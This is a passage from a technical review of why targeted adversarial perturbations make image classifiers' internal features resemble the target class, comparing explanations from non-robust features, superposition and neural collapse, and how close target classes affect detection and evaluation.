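| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, most successful attacks exploited a weakness of one network and hardly affected the others, but at 8/255 almost none did. This suggests that attacks with a larger budget change features that other networks also use. Every attack took 100 steps, so the experiment tests the effect of the budget, not of extra steps. In addition, the score measures movement away from the original, which is not necessarily movement towards the target.

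A direct test would hold the budget fixed and compare features at different levels of confidence in the target class. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) describes a suitable attack, which stops only when the classifier's confidence in the target class reaches a preset level.

Such a test might show that similarity rises and then falls, as in the table above. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) reports that the point of highest confidence in the target class is not necessarily the point nearest the target mean. Confidence in that type of classifier depends on how much further away the other classes are, and very high confidence occurs only far outside the range of ordinary images. Images with such high confidence were almost perfectly detectable.

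### Features that predict the target class

Perturbations may also contain real evidence for the target class that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust.

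Suppose a texture feature averages +2 for one class and −2 for the other. It still predicts the class well if an attacker can shift it by 0.5, but it indicates the wrong class if the attacker can shift it by 3. Ordinary training favors any feature that predicts the label, so the network learns to rely on both robust and non-robust features.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues attacked every image in a training set, targeting either a random class or the next class in the list. They relabelled each image with its target class and trained a new network on the result. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. On CIFAR-10 the attack had a Euclidean budget of 0.5, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2 levels out of 255. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on unmodified test images with their correct labels. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine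 broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets as labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next class as labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The results for the next class are the most striking because a network that learned to recognise the visible objects would have mislabelled nearly every test image as the next class. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned something about the target classes from the perturbations. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the next class.

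This could explain the similarity in the high layers. If the attack adds patterns that real car wheel images contain, channels that detect those patterns will respond to the attacked cat as they do to a car wheel. The explanation also fits the view that attacks transfer between networks through shared features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images were also those the original attacks fooled most often.

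Other interpretations of the result are possible. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that faint robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy obtained with random targets. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* treats the experiment as a form of distillation, in which the new network copies the attacked one by training on its mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a copy could do well on real images only if the copied features were useful for classifying them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only in supervised image classification, and asks whether the features would help in other kinds of learning.

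In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that an attack can produce the target label without any such features. The attack lowered the target-class loss on one ResNet-18 while lowering the source-class loss on ten others. It used the budget of 8/255 and the ten sign steps common on CIFAR-10. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD, and the relabelled training sets use the next class as the target.

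| Result | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target label on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Target label on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Share of test images given the next class's label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's images learned almost nothing about the target classes. It mostly learned to give the visible objects the wrong names. Ilyas and colleagues accept that attacks like Nakkiran's exist and say they never claimed that useful features explain every adversarial image.

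The column for ordinary PGD is also relevant because that attack is nearly identical to the iterative sign attack. The new network learned something about the target classes from PGD's perturbations, but the visible source-class content influenced it more. In this test, an image attacked with sign steps contained useful evidence for both classes.

Crawford and colleagues also applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to images from both kinds of attack. Images from ordinary targeted PGD kept the target label 95.1% of the time, while images from Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the source label 85.7% of the time. Real photographs of a class also keep their label under such changes, so ordinary PGD images resemble the target class in this respect too.

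### Interference between features

A target logit can also rise because other features leak into it. In a network with more features to represent than dimensions to hold them, the features cannot all have perpendicular directions. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, the network reads feature j as

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

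where the sum runs over all other features. The sum is interference. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so it usually stays small. An attacker can make it large by activating many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the target's direction by 0.1, raising every one of them by 0.2 adds 2 to the target's score, although the target feature itself hasn't changed.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in small models that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training on attacked inputs reduced superposition.

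Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet-18 with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. In the last group of layers, ordinary images activated 126 directions on average, FGSM images 128, and PGD images 351. The increase suggests that PGD activates many features unrelated to either class, since replacing one class's features with another's should have left the number about the same. However, an autoencoder may need more directions to describe any unusual activation. Gorton and Lewis also could not vary the amount of superposition in ResNet-18, so they could not test its effect on attacks there.

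In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the last layer's weights for each class c, w_c, as that class's direction. They first studied a small linear network, for which they could calculate the best attack exactly. If W maps inputs to features, the Euclidean perturbation that best raises class t over class s is proportional to Wᵀ(w_t − w_s). The perturbations that PGD found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, its features no longer overlapped, and 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial example.

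They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. Their theory predicts that an attack from s to t will also change the score of any other class c, in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s). In one example, an attack from truck to car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The researchers correlated the predicted changes with the actual effects of the perturbations, leaving out the source and target classes. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

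Some of this decline follows from the measure. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the class directions can be nearly perpendicular, so the predicted side effects are all close to zero and vary too little to correlate with anything. The network with two dimensions also classified poorly, with an accuracy of 58.7%. A more realistic test removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. As the network's effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

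Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. On their account, an attacked image scores highly for the target class through a combination of features that ordinary images rarely or never produce. It would therefore resemble the target class in the direction that the last layer uses to score that class, but be abnormal in other directions.

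### Class means late in training

The example with two classes assumed that each class's weights point towards the average of its images. This becomes nearly true in networks trained long after they stop making errors on the training set. In this pattern, known as neural collapse, the features of all training images in a class gather around their mean, and the class means, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart. The last layer's weights line up with the means, so the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean. With C classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/(C − 1), which for ten classes is an angle of about 96 degrees.

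Neural collapse extends the last-layer argument because, if w_t points along the target class's mean feature vector, raising the target's logit also pushes the image's features toward those of real target-class images.

Su and colleagues tested this on VGG and ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes through the training set. They used the iterative sign attack with a maximum perturbation of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255, and targeted the next class in the list. Every attack succeeded, and the average features of the attacked images pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the target class's average features. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the original clusters, so the size of the perturbation alone does not explain the move toward the target class.

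This is the strongest result for close similarity under the attack studied here, but the averages matched only in angle, and their lengths varied from class to class. The attacked images were also more scattered than ordinary ones. Averaging can hide such scatter. Two images with features (10, 6) and (10, −6) average to (10, 0), which is the target mean in the earlier example, although each image is 6 away from it.

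The result also concerns training images, and Su and colleagues confirmed that features do not collapse in the same way on test images. An ImageNet network that still makes training errors has not reached the stage at which collapse appears. Collapse grows gradually through the layers, which could help explain why similarity to the target is greatest near the output, but it does little to explain the similarity in the middle layers.

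### Where the explanations differ

All three explanations predict some similarity to the target class near the output. They differ on what produces it and what else should be true of the attacked image.

| Question | Predictive features | Interference | Neural collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attack add? | Faint patterns found in real target images | Small amounts of many overlapping features | No specific prediction |
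| Will another network see the target class? | Yes, if it learned the same patterns | Yes, if its features overlap in the same way | No specific prediction |
| How does the image resemble real target images? | It shares some of their patterns | It has a high target score but an unusual mix of features | Its last feature vector points the same way |
| Are some targets closer than others? | Yes, if classes share patterns | Yes, if class directions overlap | No, once collapse is complete |

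The last row counts against complete collapse as a description of ordinary ImageNet networks, since some targets need much larger perturbations than others.

Nakkiran's images could help distinguish between the explanations. The classifier gives them the target label, but they seem to lack features that predict the target class. If predictive features cause the similarity, these images should resemble the target class much less than ordinary PGD images do, especially in the middle layers. If the geometry of the last layer is enough to cause it, their final feature vectors should still point towards the target mean.

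Predictive features are the best-supported explanation for ordinary attacks with the usual budgets, because the evidence comes from what new networks learned from the perturbations. The evidence for interference comes mostly from small or deliberately narrowed networks. Neural collapse describes where the features end up and is compatible with either explanation.

Predictive features and interference may also be parts of one explanation. Gorton and Lewis suggest that new networks could learn from the relabelled images because the perturbations contained interfering combinations of useful features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and less superposition. In its experiments, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary models did, and the dropped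 features had interfered more with other features than the remaining ones had.

### Adversarially trained networks

If non-robust features let an attack reach the target class without visibly changing the image, an attack on a network that has learned to avoid those features should need visible changes. Crawford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by repeating another experiment from Ilyas and colleagues. They changed a source image to match its last feature vector to that of a target image, much as Sabour and colleagues had done, but did not require the pixel changes to be small.

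Images altered by feature matching with an ordinary ResNet-50 still looked like their source images, while those made with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 looked related to the target class. The researchers then trained an ordinary network on the images made with the adversarially trained one and used this new network to match features. The results again looked like the source images. The new network was also far less robust, with an accuracy of 2.0% under a targeted attack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

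Small perturbations also have less effect on the features of an adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues estimated the smallest perturbation, measured by its largest change to any pixel value, that would alter features shared by several networks of the same kind. Its size averaged 0.013 for ordinary networks and 0.051 for adversarially trained ones, or about 3 and 13 levels out of 255.

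Studies of adversarially trained networks also bear on the other two explanations, superposition and neural collapse. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders described the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than those of normally trained ones, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Neural collapse also occurs in adversarially trained networks, but in Su and colleagues' experiments the attacked training images stayed near the mean of their own class. Collapse alone therefore does not make images jump to the target class; the perturbation must also be able to move their features that far.

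The results for adversarially trained networks do not carry over directly to ordinary ones. If an image made with an adversarially trained network shows car wheel patterns, that does not mean an image made with an ordinary VGG-16 contains fainter versions of them. There may still be some connection, because *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. Its evidence is that a classifier trained on images where only non-robust features were useful did well above chance on test images where only robust features were useful.

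## Target classes close to the original class

Wang and colleagues found no clear divergence in their "tiger cat" example, which they attribute to overlap between the two classes' routing paths. If so, the image may have moved all the way to the target class, but the classes are so similar that the move is hard to see. The image may instead have moved only part of the way, because a small change in its features was enough to change the label.

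### Complete and partial moves

Suppose an image has the typical features of its source class, and an attack gives it the typical features of the target class. If the two classes' typical features correlate at 0.9, the attack lowers the correlation between the image's features and the original's only from 1 to 0.9. If they correlate at 0.1, the correlation with the original falls to 0.1. The table also includes an image whose features move only halfway to the target's, assuming feature vectors of equal length.

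| Correlation between the classes | No move | Halfway | Complete move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (close target) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 (distant target) | 1 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

A halfway move and a complete one differ by 0.64 when the target is distant but by only 0.07 when it is close, and random variation between two fits of the gates could hide the smaller difference. The correlation with the target class is no more helpful, because it starts at 0.9 and cannot rise above 1.

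Two classes can overlap because the network uses the same parts of the picture to recognize them. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (2020) examined attacks on bird species classifiers. Some attacked images activated regions that look similar in the true and the wrong species, such as the beak. A channel that detects such a beak can stay on the routing path when the attack changes the label.

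ImageNet's labels add to the overlap, because the many tabbies labelled "tiger cat" make a typical "tiger cat" path partly a typical tabby path.

### A measurement that would separate the explanations

A better measure would compare the image's move with the gap between the two classes. Let h and h′ be the features of the original and the attacked image at one layer, and μ_s and μ_t the average features of ordinary source-class and target-class images. The share of the gap that the attack has covered is

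P = (h′ − h) · (μ_t − μ_s) / ‖μ_t − μ_s‖².

P is 0 if the features have not moved towards the target and 1 if they have moved by the full difference between the averages. Movement in unrelated directions does not affect P. For close targets, P should be about 1 if the overlap explanation is right and nearer 0.5 if a partial move is the reason. At 0.5, a classifier that picks the nearest class average changes its label for a typical source image.

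The result would depend on when the attack stops. Suppose each step moves the features by 1 towards the target. The table compares a gap of 4 with a gap of 16.

| Gap between the classes | Label changes at step | P at that step | P after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (close target) | 3 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 16 (distant target) | 9 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

An attack that runs for a fixed number of steps can therefore go further past a close target than past a distant one. Wang and colleagues always took ten steps, which makes a complete move to "tiger cat" more plausible. Researchers could settle the question by measuring P both when the label changes and after the last step. They would need many images, several targets per image and classes with more reliable labels than "tiger cat". For routing paths, they would also have to fit the gates several times to measure how much P varies by chance.

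No published study appears to have compared an attacked image's activations layer by layer for close and distant target classes. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) makes a similar comparison, between an attacked image's activations and those of the correct class, the wrong class and other images. It found that the activations shift towards the wrong class, and suggests that the wrong class is usually the closest one. Its results are averaged over all pairs of classes, so they cannot show whether close pairs behave differently.

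### Evidence from fine-grained datasets

The nearest existing test comes from Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*. They attacked a ResNet-152 with the iterative sign attack and used a second model to turn its features into scores for attributes such as "blue head" or "white belly". One dataset had 50 kinds of animal, and another, CUB, had 200 species of bird. For images whose label changed, they compared two distances:

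- how far the attack had moved the image's predicted attributes
- how far apart the attributes of the correct and the wrong class were.

For the animals, the first distance was smaller than the second, so the attributes had moved only part of the way. For the birds, the two distributions overlapped, which is consistent with the attributes moving all the way between close classes. But distance doesn't measure direction, so the attributes could have moved far enough without ending up near those of the wrong species. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (2019) provides some evidence against this, since it found that most attacked images had attributes closer to the wrong class than to the correct one.

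Gulshad and colleagues' accuracy figures are evidence against this. With the smallest budget, 0.01, the ordinary classifier's accuracy on birds fell from 81% to 31%. The accuracy of a classifier that used only the predicted attributes fell by about 20 percentage points, from 76.9% to roughly 57%. At least a quarter of the birds must therefore have had a wrong label from the ordinary classifier but attributes that still matched the right species, so those images cannot have moved all the way to the wrong class.

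Gulshad and colleagues explain the larger relative move for birds by saying that similar species share many attributes, so many attributes have to change. This is hard to follow, because species that share most of their attributes differ in only a few. A simpler explanation is that an attack with a fixed budget moves the features by a similar amount in both datasets, and that amount is a larger fraction of the distance between similar classes.

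There is better evidence that close classes need smaller pixel changes. *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) picked three sets of 50 bird species from CUB and trained a ResNet-50 classifier on each. It used DeepFool to estimate the smallest change that would produce any wrong label, as a fraction of the image's Euclidean norm.

| Set of 50 species | Smallest change | Accuracy after five DeepFool steps |
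|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.0095 | 1.07% |
| Random | 0.0159 | 3.74% |
| Least similar | 0.0216 | 6.94% |

The most similar species needed less than half as much change as the least similar ones. *DAFA* (2024) likewise found that a class's accuracy under attack tends to be lower if the class is close to others, while the spread of its own images made no clear difference. Neither result shows which of the two explanations is right. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses a class boundary, so by design it moves images only part of the way.

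*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a related pattern in attacks on 12 models that answer questions about pictures. For every model, the source and target images were more similar, on average, in successful attacks than in failed ones. The differences were small, and the paper does not treat them as proof that similarity causes success.

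### Three kinds of closeness

Two bird species are close in nearly every sense, but other pairs of classes can be close in one sense and far apart in another. Two classes are close in appearance if their pictures look alike to a person, and close in meaning if they lie near each other in WordNet. The usual measure of closeness in meaning is Wu–Palmer similarity, which is twice the depth of the two classes' nearest common ancestor divided by the sum of their own depths. Two classes at depth 10 score 0.9 if that ancestor is at depth 9, and 0.2 if it is at depth 2.

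The third kind is closeness in the classifier itself. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) measures it by the cosine similarity between two classes' weights in the last layer. In GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, 95% of class pairs score below 0.1. Wu–Palmer scores are generally higher, with half of the pairs above 0.4 and 95% below 0.7.

The pairs in the table are all unusually close in GoogLeNet's weights, although none is close in meaning.

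| Pair | Appearance | Meaning | Similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| brain coral, jackfruit | similar surface patterns | an animal and a fruit (Wu–Palmer 0.46) | 0.23 |
| yurt, alp | similar outline, with sky and landscape around it | a tent and a mountain | 0.137 |
| eggnog, mixing bowl | different objects, but both kinds of picture contain bowls | a drink and a container | 0.25 |

A person would not mistake eggnog for a mixing bowl, but the network learned both classes from whole photographs, and nearly all the eggnog pictures have a setting much like that of a mixing bowl. Conversely, a Siamese cat and a tiger both belong to the cat family, but their coats look quite different.

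In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) use such disagreements to find out what a network has learned. They link the classes whose weights are most similar and check how general each pair's common ancestor is in WordNet. A very general ancestor can point to shared surroundings, purely visual features or inconsistent labels. They also compare these links with the errors a network makes on ordinary images. The links matched the errors better in networks whose linked classes had more specific common ancestors.

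Similarity in meaning can agree only roughly with a classifier's similarity ranking. When Filus and Cruz-Duarte targeted the class closest in meaning to the original, the label after the attack was on average 12% of the way down the network's ranking for targets chosen with WordNet, and 22% for targets chosen with TinyLLAMA. Full agreement would give about 0.1%. The averages include attacks that missed their target, so they overstate the disagreement.

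The tiger-cat question depends on how close the two classes' features or gates are at the layer under study. A small distance in WordNet makes an overlap likely but does not guarantee it, and last-layer weights do not show whether the classes overlap in the middle layers.

### Detecting attacks with a close target

A detector based on diverging features should be weakest when the target is close. In the correlation example, a complete move to the close target lowers the correlation with the original by 0.1. The detector does not have the original for comparison, so if ordinary photographs of one class differ from each other by more than 0.1, the change falls within normal variation. Wang and colleagues tested their detector mostly on distant targets, so the size of this weakness is unknown.

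Other detectors depend less on the distance between the classes. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise to an image and measure how the logits change. Noise partly undoes an attack, so the true class's logit tends to rise relative to that of the wrong label. For an unmodified image the change has no particular direction. If y is the label the network gives and z is another class, the test measures

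(w_z − w_y) · (φ(x + η) − φ(x)),

where φ(x) is the last feature vector of image x, η is the noise and w_z and w_y are the last layer's weights for the two classes.

Roth and colleagues then subtract the average change for that pair of classes and divide by its standard deviation, so that each change is measured against what is normal for those two classes. This matters for close pairs, because noise may often shift an ordinary tabby towards "tiger cat". On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, the method detected 99% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones. Detection could still be weaker for close pairs if few of the attacks ended in a close class, because those attacks would have little effect on the average.

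### Near-miss labels as successes

Failing to detect a change from "tabby cat" to "tiger cat" may matter very little. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) ask whether such a change is an adversarial success or merely a plausible misclassification. They used 19,025 validation images that seven networks, five convolutional and two vision transformers, had all classified correctly. They attacked the images with PGD (50 steps, with a budget of 38/255) and with Carlini and Wagner's attack. They made each adversarial image on one network and tested it on the others, and collected 289,244 cases in which another network gave a wrong label.

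In 71% of these cases, the wrong label was among the five most probable classes for the unmodified image. A wrong label chosen at random would be among them only 0.4% of the time, since the correct class took one of the five places. The wrong label also tended to belong to the same group of animals as the correct one. The last column of the table gives the share that random wrong labels would produce.

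| Source class | Classes in the group | Wrong label from the same group | Random wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Reptiles | 36 | 62.8% | 3.5% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

The design probably raised these shares, because stopping at the first wrong label favours classes that were already probable. A companion paper by Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, describes how they made the images. Each attack targeted a random class, with up to five attempts. After every step they checked whether another network now labelled the image differently, and they kept the image with the smallest perturbation that changed the label.

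The figures also describe labels from networks that the attacker did not attack directly, so they are weak evidence of how often an attack reaches a distant target on the attacked network.

Mopuri and colleagues propose three measures that take the severity of an error into account:

- Fooling rate at rank K is the share of images whose original label drops out of the K most probable classes.
- QI-Wup is the share whose new label has a Wu–Palmer similarity to the old one below a threshold, such as 0.7.
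- QI-Vis is the same for the similarity of the last layer's weights, with a threshold of 0.1.

In a test of seven attacks on four networks with 10,000 correctly classified images, DeepFool changed labels reliably but never pushed the original label below third place. Its fooling rate on VGG-19, averaged over ranks up to 100 as an area under the curve, was 0.02, compared with 0.59 for the iterative attack towards the least likely class and 0.68 for PGD. The plain error rate does not show this difference. Among the attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image, the least-likely-class attack also caused the most confusion between classes with distant meanings.

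The targeted versions of these measures work badly for close targets. Mopuri and colleagues suggest counting an attack as a success if the new label is merely similar to the target, although their printed formula gives a 1 to dissimilar labels. "Tabby cat" and "tiger cat" are both kinds of domestic cat in WordNet, so their similarity would be well above 0.7. An attack meant to change "tabby cat" to "tiger cat" would then count as a success even if the label stayed the same.

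The opposing view is that every induced error counts in a security test. Mopuri and colleagues themselves accept that all label changes are equal in terms of robustness. Such a test checks whether a change that people can hardly see alters the output, and a switch between two dog breeds shows that it does. Confusing close classes can also be harmful. For example, a classifier could cause an accident by confusing two speed-limit signs that differ by a single digit.

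This view is sounder for claims about whether a network is stable. But the error rate alone is a poor guide to how much damage an attack can do on ImageNet, because many of its classes are similar. Researchers can support both kinds of claim by publishing the error rate together with a measure of how severe the errors are.

### Recognisable features in perturbations

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) found clearer target-class features in the perturbations when the target class was close to the original class. This result at first seems to conflict with the tiger-cat case.

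A perturbation made on one network usually looks like noise. Menn and colleagues therefore attacked each image on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies per network, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. For untargeted attacks, the average showed the original object with its light and dark areas reversed, so adding it to the image lowers the object's contrast. People who saw only these averages for the basic iterative method chose the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

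The averaged perturbations were also effective attacks. Menn and colleagues took the sign of each average and used it to change every pixel value by 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale. This reduced accuracy on four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2%.

Targeted attacks added features of the new class. When the target for a Siamese cat was "tiger", its fur and blue eyes turned orange and its stripes became stronger. A hen with the target "cock" gained a larger, redder crest and brighter feathers. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced these pictures, but an earlier version of the study, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), reports similar results for the targeted iterative sign attack, run with 50 steps of 0.0008 and a budget of 0.02.

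Averaging the perturbations across networks showed no clear features when the target class was far from the original, such as a cat image targeted as a car or a car image targeted as a snake. Menn and colleagues explain that there are many ways to turn a car into a snake, so each network's perturbation adds something different and these additions cancel out in the average. Turning a hen into a cock takes much the same changes on every network, so those changes remain in the average.

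For example, suppose each perturbation has a part common to all networks and an independent part of size 1. Averaging the perturbations over 270 networks leaves the common part unchanged and shrinks the independent part to 1/√270, or about 0.06. A common part of 0.2, which a close target might have, is then clearly visible in the average, but a common part of 0.02, which a distant target might have, is still hidden. The perturbation on any single network could be equally strong in both cases.

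The study therefore measures how consistent a change is across networks, while the routing-path experiment measures how far one image's routing path shifts within one network. A picture of the perturbation shows only what the attack altered, such as the crest, whereas the correlation between two routing paths also reflects everything that stayed the same, which for a hen and a cock is most of the bird. A close target can thus produce an obvious crest in the averaged perturbation and almost no divergence in the routing path.

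The evidence for this contrast is thin, since Menn and colleagues show only two close pairs and did not ask people to identify the target class from the perturbations. Features of the target class can also be visible when the target is distant. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), which compares a normally trained ResNet-50 with a robust one, shows boats misclassified as cars after the perturbation added shapes like wheels.
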